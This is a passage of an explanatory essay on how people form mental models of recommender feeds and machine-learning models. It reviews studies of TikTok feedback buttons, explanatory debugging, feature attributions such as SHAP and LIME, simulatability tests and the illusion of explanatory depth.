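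When the researchers asked participants how they would change their feeds, the participants used only two of the ten theories. They said they would interact more or less with particular friends or use Facebook's settings. Eight of the 40 could not think of any way to do it. This makes sense because many of the other theories don't suggest anything to do. Someone who thinks that Facebook picks posts at random has no reason to try anything. One participant, asked how she would get her cousin's post to appear, said of Facebook, "If they told me what to do, I would do it!"

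Many Twitter users were in a similar position in February 2016, after BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter would replace its chronological timeline with one ordered by an algorithm. *Algorithms ruin everything* (DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz, 2017), which describes the report as false, analysed 102,827 tweets that used the hashtag #RIPTwitter, with about 10,000 coded by hand and the rest classified by machine learning. Only 23% of the hand-coded tweets expressed any theory of the algorithm. About 69% of those said only that it would change the timeline somehow, disrupt its chronological order or make Twitter like Facebook, without saying how it would choose tweets. The remaining theories were that it would favour popular tweets, Twitter's own interests or whatever it calculated that the user wanted.

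People with more specific theories tended to make more specific complaints, such as that they would lose live commentary on events. DeVito and colleagues could not show that the theories caused the complaints, and the tweets were about a system that people had not yet used. But these users clearly knew about the algorithm, and most still had no theory of what it would respond to.

### Why users' own tests mislead them

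People who have a theory often test it by changing their behaviour. One of Eslami's participants ignored some friends to see fewer of their posts. Others commented on their own posts, hoping more people would see them.

Suppose someone "likes" several of her cousin's posts and sees more of the cousin the following week. The likes may be the cause, but the cousin may also have posted more that week or been unusually popular with other people, or Facebook may have changed its algorithm. To tell which, she would need to know what her feed would have looked like without the likes. Having a friend try the same thing may not help much, because the friend's feed depends on a different history. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) found that even the degree of personalisation varies between users.

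Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, made a comparison that an ordinary user can't. They ran automated TikTok accounts and copied one account's viewing history to several others, so that all started with similar recommendations. They then had the copies respond differently to the videos they were shown. In one test, the original account had watched a lot of cooking videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the next videos for copies that kept watching them, 16% for copies that skipped them, and 4.75% for copies that marked each one "Not Interested", which was close to the level for accounts with no history.

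The button therefore works, at least under these conditions. But its advantage over skipping was less consistent when the researchers repeated the comparison 15 times with videos about cooking, fitness and sports betting. "Not Interested" did significantly better in ten runs, and the other five showed no significant difference. Someone who tried each method once could easily conclude that the button was no better than skipping.

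In the last stage, some of the accounts started watching videos on the unwanted topic again. The topic made a significant comeback in 11 of the 15 runs where the account had earlier skipped the videos, and in five of the 15 where it had pressed "Not Interested". Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse. Because these accounts had resumed watching, the result does not show that unwanted topics return on their own. But a person trying to avoid betting videos might watch a few without thinking of it as a request for more.

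Real users are also less consistent than these accounts, which had only one interest and responded to every video on it in the same way. Kaplan and colleagues point out that a measurable reduction may still be smaller than a user expects after pressing "Not Interested".

Users report very different results from such buttons. In *Making Sense of Audience Change*, Zhou and Zhou (2026) studied 262 comments on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, after it launched a World Cup channel in June 2026. Many commenters thought the platform was trying to attract men. One user said that a single click on "not interested" basically got rid of a type of content. Another reported clicking it at least fifty times and still seeing World Cup posts. Both may have described their own feeds accurately. The platform may have been promoting World Cup posts to everyone, but the second user could not have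 known this from one feed.

The comments also suggest that people still respond differently depending on whether they blame an algorithm or each other. Seventy comments gave a cause for the changes on the platform and proposed or described a response. Users who blamed the algorithm mostly turned to technical measures such as retraining or filtering their feeds. Those who blamed other users were more likely to favour blocking them, confronting them or teaching them how to behave. The association was strong, but the comments came from eight busy discussions, and Zhou and Zhou could not tell whether the explanation or the response came first.

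A user's theory of how a feed works can go out of date even if it was once correct. Researchers test such theories far more carefully than most users do, but *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that their audits of the platform reproduce poorly and that the findings remain valid only for a short time.

### What would a useful explanation of a feed contain?

Some users would benefit from learning what the buttons do. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) cites a survey in which 44% of YouTube users did not know that "Not interested" was meant to affect their recommendations. On TikTok, Kaplan and colleagues had to open the "Share" menu or press and hold a video to find the equivalent button. A sentence on where the button is and what it does would give users the functional model they need.

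Platforms' explanations of why a post appeared seem to have helped less. According to *The Ranking Effect*, early research on explanations in Facebook's News Feed found limited benefits, partly because the explanations were too generic or had too little to do with the individual user. *To Explain Or Not To Explain* (2025), a user study of social media recommendations, found that some participants didn't know platforms offered explanations.

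The algorithm itself may also limit what an explanation can achieve. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms. Participants, who did not know how the algorithm worked, then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher.

Popowski and colleagues expected people to predict an algorithm's behaviour well only if it met three conditions. The algorithm had to rank by something that came readily to mind and formed a single coherent idea, and people had to apply that idea in the same way as the algorithm did. Participants predicted best when an algorithm met all three conditions, even if it used a large language model. When an algorithm failed any of them, participants' accuracy was close to chance, even for some algorithms that only counted certain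 words.

This suggests that an explanation can help people predict some feeds more than others. If a feed ranks posts by how often they contain "I" or "we", people may not notice the pattern, but one sentence of explanation would probably let them predict the order. If it combines likes, hidden viewing times, recency and advertising value, people still couldn't use a list of those factors to work out which of two posts will come first. The algorithms in the experiment also stayed the same throughout the task, so a real feed is probably harder to predict.

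Adding more controls does not necessarily solve the problem either. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) points out that controls are usually designed for users who know which adjustment to make, but some people know only that something about their feed feels wrong. *PILOT* (2025), which is about tools for shaping one's own feed, adds that people often struggle to see what effect their feedback has had.

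A platform could show users whether their feedback changed its recommendations. After someone marks betting videos "Not Interested", for example, the app could report how many it recommended in the week before and the week after. This would be more informative than a message thanking the user for their feedback, though a drop might still have another cause, such as the end of the football season. The platform can check this better than the user can, because it can compare the feeds of many similar people who did and didn't press the button.

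## A music recommender that explained itself

Facebook users had to guess what their feed responded to. Between 2012 and 2015, researchers at Oregon State University and City University London ran three studies of what happens when users get an explanation instead. Two studies used music recommenders, and one used a program that sorts messages into folders. The researchers treated correcting these systems as a form of debugging. Only the listener can tell when a recommender has misjudged their taste, so the listener has to correct it, usually without any training in software.

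### Fifteen extra minutes on how the radio works

For *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues built an internet radio service called AuPair and gave it to 62 people, only one of whom knew any computer science. Users started a station by naming an artist. They could then rate songs, complain that a song was too mellow, or tell the station to prefer or avoid music that fitted a description such as "garage rock".

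Everyone had a 15-minute tutorial on using AuPair. Thirty of them had another 15 minutes on how it chose songs, which was meant to give them a structural model. They learned, for example, that AuPair judged how similar artists were from the words people used to describe them, using a standard measure that gives more weight to words that are common in descriptions of one artist and rare elsewhere. Someone who wants music like the early Beatles will therefore get better results by asking for "Merseybeat" than for "oldies".

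The researchers tested people's mental models with six multiple-choice questions. Each gave a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles, and asked which of four actions would best achieve it. Participants also reported how many options they could rule out, so confident answers earned the most points if right and lost the most if wrong. They then used AuPair at home as they liked, for at least two hours in total, and took the test again on the fifth day.

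The group with the extra lesson scored significantly higher both times, and neither group's average changed much in between. Some of that advantage may be plain recall, because the researchers wrote the lesson by going through everything a user could do in AuPair and describing how the recommender would respond. But covering those actions and responses also made the lesson useful. The lesson on the CoAuthor writing assistant had no such connection to the errors people needed to catch, and it did not help them catch more.

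Using the AuPair radio made people without the extra lesson almost as confident in their own account of it as those who had taken the lesson, although their answers did not improve. On the first day, they rated their confidence at 4.5 out of 7, compared with 5.6 for those who had taken the lesson. By the fifth day, the ratings were 5.25 and 5.3.

According to the abstract, the people whose mental models improved most were significantly more likely to get the recommender working to their satisfaction. The evidence for this is thin. Neither the extra lesson nor a high score on the final test predicted how satisfied people were with their playlists. Improvement between the two tests did, but only marginally (p = 0.053), and it accounted for about 6% of the variation in satisfaction. People who improved more were also somewhat more likely to think their effort had been worthwhile. Kulesza and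 colleagues think that better understanding led to better control, but people who liked their playlists may instead have paid more attention to the controls. Some participants were unhappy for reasons that a better mental model could not have fixed, since AuPair had songs by only about 5,300 artists.

### Six weeks outside the manager's door

An earlier field study also found that people learn little about how a system works just by using it. *How it Works* (Tullio, Dey and colleagues, 2007) followed eight office workers in a university's human resources department for six weeks. A screen outside each of their managers' doors showed a colour between red and green to indicate how interruptible the manager probably was. Software estimated this from data such as office sound and the manager's keyboard and mouse activity. It had learned to do so over three months in which the managers regularly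 reported how interruptible they were. In one of the two buildings, the screen also listed up to three reasons for the colour, such as "talking detected".

Over the weeks, the workers ruled out some of the sensors they had first suspected, such as cameras, but their overall theories of how the system worked hardly changed, whether or not they could see the reasons. One worker believed throughout that the manager set the colour by hand. When the screen was red but the manager was free, this worker supposed that the manager "hadn't hit the key". The worker saw the list of reasons but took it as the manager's justification for the colour. Three workers came fairly close to the real mechanism, and two of them had never seen any reasons.

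Eight people are too few to show that the reasons had no effect, but Tullio and colleagues give a convincing explanation of why they had so little effect. The screen showed what the software had detected, but not how it combined this with what it had learned from the managers' reports. Someone with the wrong theory of how the software worked could easily fit "talking detected" into that theory.

The list also left out some of the patterns the software relied on, because they made no sense to people and the researchers could not put them into words. For two of the four managers, the displayed patterns predicted as well as the full set. For another, the full set was right 98.2% of the time and the displayed patterns alone only 86.5%, so even a worker who studied that manager's screen carefully could not have made sense of every change of colour.

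### Nothing but the truth, and the whole truth

Designers can simplify an explanation by leaving things out or by describing the system as simpler than it is. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) distinguished these using two terms from logic. Soundness is how truthfully an explanation describes the system, as far as it goes ("nothing but the truth", in the words of the courtroom oath). Completeness is how much of the system it covers ("the whole truth").

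The researchers built a music recommender that worked in two stages. It first searched the records of about 200,000 users of the music service Last.fm for the 15 whose listening best matched a participant's five chosen artists, and took 20 more artists from those users' records. It then chose songs by those artists using 100 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on features such as loudness, tempo and "danceability". Each tree voted on whether the participant would like a song, and the recommender played the songs with the most votes.

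Seventeen people listened to up to eight songs each, with explanations on paper, and after each song they said why they thought the recommender had picked it. They were split into four groups:

| Explanation | Reason given for the song | Similar listeners shown | Certainty shown | Flow chart of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High soundness, high completeness | Several of the real trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
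| Medium on both | One tree that imitated the 100 | 10 | Yes | No |
| High soundness, low completeness | Several of the real trees | 5 | No | No |
| Low soundness, high completeness | A rule about a single feature | 15 | Yes | Yes |

All four groups also had a full list of the features the recommender could use. Even the most truthful sheets showed only a sample of the trees (four in the published example), so they were incomplete in that respect.

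People given the fullest and most truthful explanations got three of the four highest scores for their mental models, and only they correctly described how the recommender picked songs. Kulesza and colleagues had expected these explanations to overwhelm people and the medium ones to work best, but most of the medium group scored near the bottom, as did the people who saw the real trees but little else. Both groups that saw the real trees asked more questions and expressed more uncertainty than the rest, and they tended to pore over the complicated song sheet and neglect the other sheets.

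The single-feature rule caused a different problem. One participant, whose sheets kept giving loudness as the reason, could not see why the recommender would ignore energy or anything else. It hadn't, so the participant was right to be suspicious. People in this group gave the three lowest ratings of trust in the explanations. They also doubted that the explanations were complete, although no other group's explanations covered more of the system. One reason that looked false seems to have damaged their trust in the accurate sheets. Yet the same group gave the highest ratings for whether the explanations were worth the effort, and had the second-highest average score. A designer who has to simplify might therefore do better to cover the whole process in less detail than to describe one part exactly.

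With four or five people in each group, these differences are only suggestive. The scores also counted correct and incorrect statements about the recommender, so people who had read more true statements could score higher by repeating them. Participants were not asked to predict whether the recommender would choose a new song. People with better mental models were, if anything, slightly less satisfied with the recommendations, which is another reason to doubt the link with satisfaction in the AuPair study.

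Everyone in the study at some point thought the recommender had information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice. One participant read the list of features several times and then asked whether the computer used the lyrics. The list was complete, but people apparently didn't take it to be. A sentence such as "The recommender cannot hear the lyrics or the voice" might have worked better, although the researchers did not try one.

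### Which question should an explanation answer?

Participants looked far more often at the sheet about why the recommender had picked a particular song than at the flow chart. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 user studies, mentions several other kinds of question that researchers distinguish. For example, a listener might want to know why the radio did not play a song they expected, what it would play if they removed an artist from their list, or how to get it to play something quieter.

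In 2009, Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami compared four types of explanation in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*. They showed more than 200 people examples of a system's decisions with answers to "why", "why not", "what if" or "how to" questions, then tested how well they understood the system. Answers to "why" gave people a better understanding of the system and more trust in it. People told why the system had not done something else understood it less well but still performed adequately.

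"Why" may not be the best question for every purpose. People in the experiment had to understand a system they could not change. Someone trying to fix their radio station also needs to know what a change would do, and a good answer to "why" may not include that.

### Correcting the reasons

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, a program that combined the two kinds of answer. It looked like an email program and sorted messages from old internet discussion groups into hockey and baseball folders. Users could see and change the reasons for each choice.

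For each folder, EluciDebug's classifier multiplied the share of the sorted messages that were already in it by the probability of finding the new message's words there. It estimated a word's probability by counting how often the word occurred in the folder and dividing by the count for all the words in its vocabulary. It also added imaginary occurrences to each count, normally one per word, so that a word missing from a folder would not reduce the whole product to zero. The classifier assigned the message to the folder with the larger product.

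Suppose EluciDebug puts the message "The goalie got booed out of the stadium" in the baseball folder. When the user opens the message, the explanation shows only the word "stadium", in the colour for baseball. Each folder holds five messages, so folder size doesn't affect the prediction. "Stadium" has occurred three times in the baseball messages and once in the hockey ones. Adding one imaginary occurrence to each count gives four and two. If the counts for all known words come to 30 in each folder, the word is twice as likely in baseball, and the program's confidence in its answer is 67%.

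The user can see that EluciDebug did not use "goalie". The program starts with only ten words and ignores all others. When the user types "goalie" into a box, the program shows how many messages contain it, to help the user judge whether to add it. None of the sorted messages contain "goalie", so when the user adds it, the word starts with one imaginary occurrence in each folder and favours neither. The user then drags the word's hockey bar upwards until it shows five occurrences.

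The total for hockey is now 35 and the total for baseball is 31. The hockey product is 2/35 × 5/35, or about 0.0082, and the baseball product is 4/31 × 1/31, or about 0.0042. The message moves to hockey with 66% confidence, and a grey background marks the change. EluciDebug also recalculates every other message, and small arrows show where its confidence has gone up or down. The user can undo the change if it made things worse.

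Without the explanations, the user could only have moved the message to the hockey folder. The program would then have had to infer which words mattered from that and similar examples.

### What the corrections achieved

Seventy-seven people with little or no programming experience spent 30 minutes making EluciDebug as accurate as they could. Forty had the full version, and 37 had a version with no explanations, in which they could only sort messages. Everyone started with ten sorted messages and 1,185 unsorted ones. On average, people with the full version added about 35 words, removed eight, adjusted others 18 times and sorted 47 messages, while people with the other version sorted 182.

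The full version produced better classifiers, with an average F1 score of 0.85 compared with 0.77. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered both by messages wrongly put in a folder and by messages wrongly left out. People who used the full version also scored 52% higher on a test of how the classifier worked, with 15.8 out of 24 compared with 10.4.

Most of that difference came from questions about words that had no obvious connection to a topic and affected the result only because they happened to occur in the sorted messages. People with the full version averaged 6.8 out of 8 on these, and the control group 2.8. But the researchers had also given the full-version group a list of important words to use during the test, like the one in EluciDebug. So the score partly shows that people could read and apply such a list, which is less than having a mental model of the system. Both groups did badly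 on questions about folder size. The full version's users averaged 1.8 out of 8, even though a bar graph in every explanation showed the folder sizes.

Text classifiers often use most or all of the words in their examples, and the gain in accuracy did not hold when Kulesza and colleagues afterwards let each person's classifier use every word in the messages that person had sorted. The control group's classifiers then had an average F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.87 for those of the people who had also made corrections. Each correction improved a classifier more than sorting a message did, but sorting was quick, and after half an hour the people who had only sorted messages had the better training material.

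Correcting reasons therefore makes most sense when examples are scarce. The researchers imagine an engineer who wants to file her colleague Bob's emails about hockey in one folder and his emails about their project in another. The hockey season may be over before Bob has sent enough of each to train a classifier, but she can type in a few words on the first day.

Being able to correct a system may also give people a reason to read its explanations. Kulesza and colleagues cite earlier research in which users who had no direct control over a system showed very little interest in explanations of any kind. EluciDebug's users rated their version more helpful than the control group rated theirs, and they did not find the task more demanding.

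### Two sentences in a weather app

Explanations in everyday apps have to work in a few seconds, without a tutorial. In *What kind of technology transparency do users appreciate?*, Hein, Ullrich and colleagues (2025) tested short explanations with 293 people, mostly students, who looked at pictures of a weather app and a sleep tracker. Some saw an explanation in words, some saw a graph with much the same information, and some saw neither. In the weather app, the text gave the number of degrees by which the real temperature could differ from the forecast, and the graph showed the same range as a band around the predicted temperature.

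People who read the text were better at picking the correct description of how the apps worked than people who saw no explanation. The graph gave no significant improvement, and people found it less satisfying than the text, although the researchers had expected them to prefer the graph. The researchers suspect that their graphs took too long to understand, so the result may not hold for graphs in general.

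Participants rated their own understanding at 6.05 out of 7 on average, but these ratings had almost no relation to whether they had picked the right description (a correlation of 0.13). Those who saw no explanation did not feel significantly less informed than those who read the text. A company that asked users how well they understood its app could therefore easily conclude, wrongly, that they needed no explanation.

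Hein and colleagues asked participants to imagine looking after a friend's lemon tree, which would not survive a night at 0°C on the balcony. Knowing that the forecast could be off by three degrees would help someone decide whether to bring the tree indoors. The researchers did not report what participants would have done with the tree, which would have tested the explanation better than having them choose among descriptions.

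### Were these systems too simple?

EluciDebug could explain itself truthfully because its designers had kept it simple for that purpose. They limited it to ten words at first and 50 at most so that users could see them all. This limit could make it much less accurate, since the control group's classifiers did much better once they could use every available word.

Kulesza and colleagues recognised that an explanation loses soundness if it describes a neural network as if it were a decision tree, and loses completeness if it covers only the top ten of a model's 10,000 features. They suggested choosing a model that needs little simplification, and left open whether their approach would suit other models. Someone sorting email can follow that advice by using a classifier that counts words, but such a classifier cannot replace an LLM. Any readable account of how an LLM produced an answer will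 leave out or simplify far more than the sheets about the 100 trees did. The finding that the fullest and most truthful explanation works best can't simply be extended to LLMs, because nobody could give users such an explanation.

Even if a company cannot explain a whole system, it can still be truthful and complete about some parts. It can tell users which files a chatbot can open, whether the chatbot can search the web, and what it has stored about them from earlier conversations. This would address the mistake that everyone made in the 2013 study, and the mistake of the programmer who thinks a coding agent cannot read certain files. The list would probably also have to state what the system cannot see, since people add their own guesses to a list of what it can see.

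Letting users correct the reasons is harder to carry over to chatbots. EluciDebug's word list was part of its calculation, so editing the list changed the calculation. A chatbot may well change its answer when a user disputes its stated reason, but that reason may not have produced the original answer. Designers can instead let users change the model's inputs, such as saved preferences or the documents it draws on. Someone who deletes a saved preference can ask the same question again and compare the answers. They need to repeat the comparison because an LLM can give different answers to the same question even when nothing has changed.

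## An apartment-price model: testing whether explanations help people predict it

EluciDebug showed its users how strongly each word pushed a message towards hockey or baseball. An explanation that shows how much each input pushed a prediction up or down is called a feature attribution. One way to test whether it helps is to show people a new case and ask them what the model will predict. Researchers call a person's ability to predict the model's output simulatability.

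### Adding up a price

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used a simple model of apartment prices on the Upper West Side of New York. It adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracts $260,000. For an apartment with two bathrooms and 1,140 square feet, it predicts:

$700,000 + $1,140,000 − $260,000 = $1,580,000

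A feature attribution usually compares a prediction with some reference. Suppose the reference is an apartment with one bathroom and 900 square feet, which the model prices at $990,000. The second bathroom then contributes $350,000 and the extra 240 square feet contribute $240,000, which accounts for the whole $590,000 difference. If the reference had two bathrooms instead, the bathrooms would contribute nothing, even though the model and its prediction would be the same.

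Because this model is linear, people can also use the contributions to work out how changing an apartment's features would change its predicted price. For example, removing a bathroom lowers the predicted price of any apartment by $350,000.

### When the model is not a simple sum

A different model might raise the price for a second bathroom only if there is also a second bedroom. It prices an apartment with one of each at $900,000. A second bedroom alone raises this to $1,000,000, a second bathroom alone makes no difference, and both together raise it to $1,200,000. It's no longer obvious how much of the extra $300,000 to credit to the bathroom, because it contributes nothing if we add it first but $200,000 if we add it after the bedroom.

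Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by averaging each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. The bathroom gets the average of $0 and $200,000, which is $100,000. The bedroom gets the average of $100,000 and $300,000, which is $200,000. These add up to the right total, but someone who reads "second bathroom: +$100,000" could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Removing the bathroom from this apartment would lower the price by $200,000, and adding one to a one-bedroom apartment would not raise it at all.

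Real models may have too many inputs to work through every combination, so software often estimates the contributions. SHAP, a widely used tool, estimates Shapley values by changing the inputs and recording how the output changes. Another tool, LIME, makes many altered copies of a case, collects the model's predictions and fits a small linear formula to the results. That formula may approximate the model poorly for cases that differ much from the original.

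An attribution can therefore be accurate about one prediction and still leave out a lot. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who learns that cholesterol contributed most to their predicted risk of a heart attack. The patient may conclude that lowering their cholesterol would be enough, but the attribution doesn't show how cholesterol interacts with blood pressure and exercise. Xuan and colleagues propose adding a second explanation that gives the smallest set of changes that would alter the prediction, but they had not yet tested this on users.

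### Predicting the model, following it and correcting it

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments on the price model, with 3,800 people in the United States. In the first, they split 1,250 people into five groups. Four groups used a model that had either two inputs or eight, with its formula either visible or hidden, and the fifth group had no model. The eight-input model also used facts such as the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway, but after rounding it gave the same prices as the two-input model for nearly all the apartments.

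People who were given a model first practised on 10 apartments and saw what each had sold for. Then, for each of 12 new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the sale price. This let the researchers measure three separate things.

The first was how well people predicted the model's output. Those who saw the two-input formula did much better than the other groups, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations as calculated from the reported test statistic. Those who saw the eight-input formula made the worst predictions, worse even than people who saw no formula.

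The researchers also measured how closely people followed the model on ten ordinary apartments, where it was on average more accurate than they were. People who saw the two-input model's formula followed the model no more closely than people who used the eight-input model with its formula hidden. The experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected a difference of $50,000. All four groups with a model priced these apartments more accurately than the group without one, but they would have done even better by copying the model's prices.

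The last two apartments tested whether people would correct a serious mistake. Both had one bedroom. One had two bathrooms, and the other, which the researchers made up, had three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-input formula prices the three-bathroom apartment at $1,516,000, because each bathroom adds $350,000 however few bedrooms there are. People who could see a formula stayed slightly closer to this mistaken price than people who could not. The published analysis implies an average difference of about $37,000, or 0.19 standard deviations. On the two-bathroom apartment, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's price.

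A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, produced much the same results. Seeing a simple formula helped people predict the model's output, but it didn't make them follow good predictions more closely, and it made them slightly worse at correcting a bad one.

### Why did the formula get in the way?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment's strange layout. They also suspect that people's guesses about what the model would predict influenced their own estimates. People who saw the two-input formula could work out that the model would give a high price, and that figure was still on the screen when they chose their own. People who saw no formula seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed too low, but this mistake may have helped them arrive at a more sensible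 price themselves.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they heard about the model, then revised their estimates. This time, people who saw a formula were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the fourth, 800 people used the two-input model without first guessing its predictions, and those who saw the formula again corrected it less. But when a message in red pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, people corrected the model more, and the formula no longer made a significant difference.

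The effect also appeared without the guesses, so they can't fully explain it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues favour information overload as the explanation, but the fourth experiment's formula had only two inputs, which is little to take in. Perhaps a visible calculation makes the result look justified. Someone who sees that three bathrooms at $350,000 each come to $1,050,000 may not question whether a one-bedroom apartment would sell for that much. The red message would have helped with either problem, so the experiment doesn't show which one caused the effect.

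Whatever the reason, the warning message helped people more than the formula did. The researchers suggest that software could give such warnings automatically, using a second model to detect unusual cases. They also suggest asking people for their own estimate first and hiding the formula until someone wants to see it.

### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

Tests of simulatability, or how well people can predict a model's output, can easily go wrong if the explanation reveals that output. LIME's explanations, for example, include the model's predicted probability, so a person given the explanation for a case can read the answer from it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed two tests that avoid this problem and gave them to 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The tests used two models. One classified sentences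 from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new cases. Next they studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. None of the explanations were about the new cases. In the counterfactual test, students saw a case and the model's output, then predicted the output for an edited version of the case. They did this once without an explanation and once with an explanation of the original case.

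Students could also have scored well by working out the right answer, since a good model is usually right. Hase and Bansal prevented this by choosing cases so that the model was wrong as often as it was right.

The study compared LIME with four other methods. One gave a rule that nearly guaranteed the same prediction, one showed the most similar example the model had learned, and one listed edits that would reverse the prediction. The fifth combined the other four. Without explanations, students correctly predicted the model's output 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for incomes. LIME improved accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20). Similar examples improved accuracy in the counterfactual tests by nearly 10 points (interval about 1 to 18). No other method significantly changed accuracy for either type of data or either type of test.

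Even these two successes are uncertain. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, and chance alone would make about one of them significant. They attribute any improvement to the explanations, but students may also have benefited from a second attempt at the same cases. But the experiment was small, with wide margins of error, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from the other methods.

The model classified the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. It switched to negative after an edit changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid". One method had explained the original prediction with a rule that applied to reviews containing "bittersweet", which didn't help students predict the result for a review without that word. Across all the methods, only seven of 13 responses to this case were right.

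Students also rated how well each explanation showed why the model had made its prediction, but their ratings did not reliably indicate whether they would predict the edited case correctly. The combined explanations got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve anyone's predictions.

### Data scientists and the spike at age 38

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted incomes from census data. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input, so a chart can show each input's effect directly.

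The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the people with high incomes with 38, the average for the whole dataset. Data scientists sometimes fill in missing values this way. As a result, the charts showed a spike at 38, which made it look like an unusually good age for earning money. Only four of the 11 participants questioned the spike. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

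On average, the data scientists noticed 2.5 of the six problems. They still rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Only 5.6% accurately explained what the scores meant on a chart for a single prediction, and more than half did not understand them at all. About half the participants received charts with the labels rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. They had less confidence in the model than the others did, but were about as willing to say it was ready for use. About two thirds of all participants leaned towards using it.

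Nobody in the survey had to put a real model into use, so their stated willingness to use the model may mean little. Their difficulty in reading the charts is more worrying. People using the GAM read their charts more accurately than people using SHAP. Those who read the charts more accurately, and those with more experience, were more cautious about using the model.

### Rate, explain, test and rate again

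The illusion of explanatory depth is the belief that you understand how something works in more detail than you do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated it in 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings fell. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

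Part of the reason may be that people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker probably wants instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio. Similarly, people may rate their understanding of a zip highly because they can use one, mistaking their functional model for a structural one.

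In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) adapted the procedure to AI explanations. Participants imagined they were lending money through a website that predicted each borrower's risk of default. The predictions came from 100 decision trees using seven inputs. A table showed 16 borrowers, with each input shaded red if it raised the predicted risk and blue if it lowered it. Participants could point at a cell to see the input's exact contribution. Having three or more dependants lowered one borrower's predicted risk by seven percentage points from the average of 32%.

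Forty people took part by video call with a researcher present, and 107 took part online by themselves. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage.

| Stage just completed | With a researcher | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at predictions without explanations | Not included | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
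| Predicting the model's output in eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing how many answers were right | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In the online group, the explanations raised people's ratings, but the average had fallen below its pre-explanation level by the end. People had learned something about the model, but much less than they thought. The online group had answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, and those with a researcher 2.85, while random guessing would have given about 1.9.

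The group with a researcher gives the clearer evidence of an illusion, because their ratings fell significantly when they tried to explain the model, before they learned their results. This group also spent longer on the task. The online group's ratings hardly changed until they saw their results, and almost anyone would lower their rating after getting five out of eight questions wrong. Neither group included people who took the test without seeing explanations, so the study doesn't show how much the explanations helped people predict.

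People may also lower their ratings without having found a particular gap in their knowledge. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon can also expose the illusion, so trying to explain something may make people more modest in general. To learn what they have misunderstood about a model, they need to make predictions and see which ones were wrong. Most of Chromik and colleagues' participants said the procedure had helped them judge their own understanding, and a company could include a short version when introducing people to a new system.

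### Have the early results held?

Hein and colleagues' 2025 study of a weather app and a sleep tracker supports the finding that people judge their own understanding badly. Xuan and colleagues cite user studies in which lay people read more into an explanation than it contained. When people were told only what change would reverse a prediction, they often inferred how much each input had contributed to it.

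In a 2026 study of political feeds, Popowski and colleagues also found that some models are much easier to predict than others, even without an explanation. This fits the difference between the two price formulas, although the number of inputs is only a rough guide to how hard a model is to predict. The study doesn't settle whether newer explanation methods work better than the five Hase and Bansal tested.

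*ALMANACS* (2023) extended simulatability tests to language models, using yes-or-no questions. The test questions differ systematically from the examples, because otherwise a predictor could do well by copying the answer to a similar example without understanding how the model reasons.

The benchmark's designers also point out that an explanation can improve predictions even if the method that produced it has no information about the model's internals. If a model is usually right, explaining why the correct answer is correct will help people predict its output. But this explanation will mislead them when the model is wrong, which is when users most need to know what it will do. Hase and Bansal guard against this problem by balancing right and wrong model predictions.

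### What prediction tests leave out

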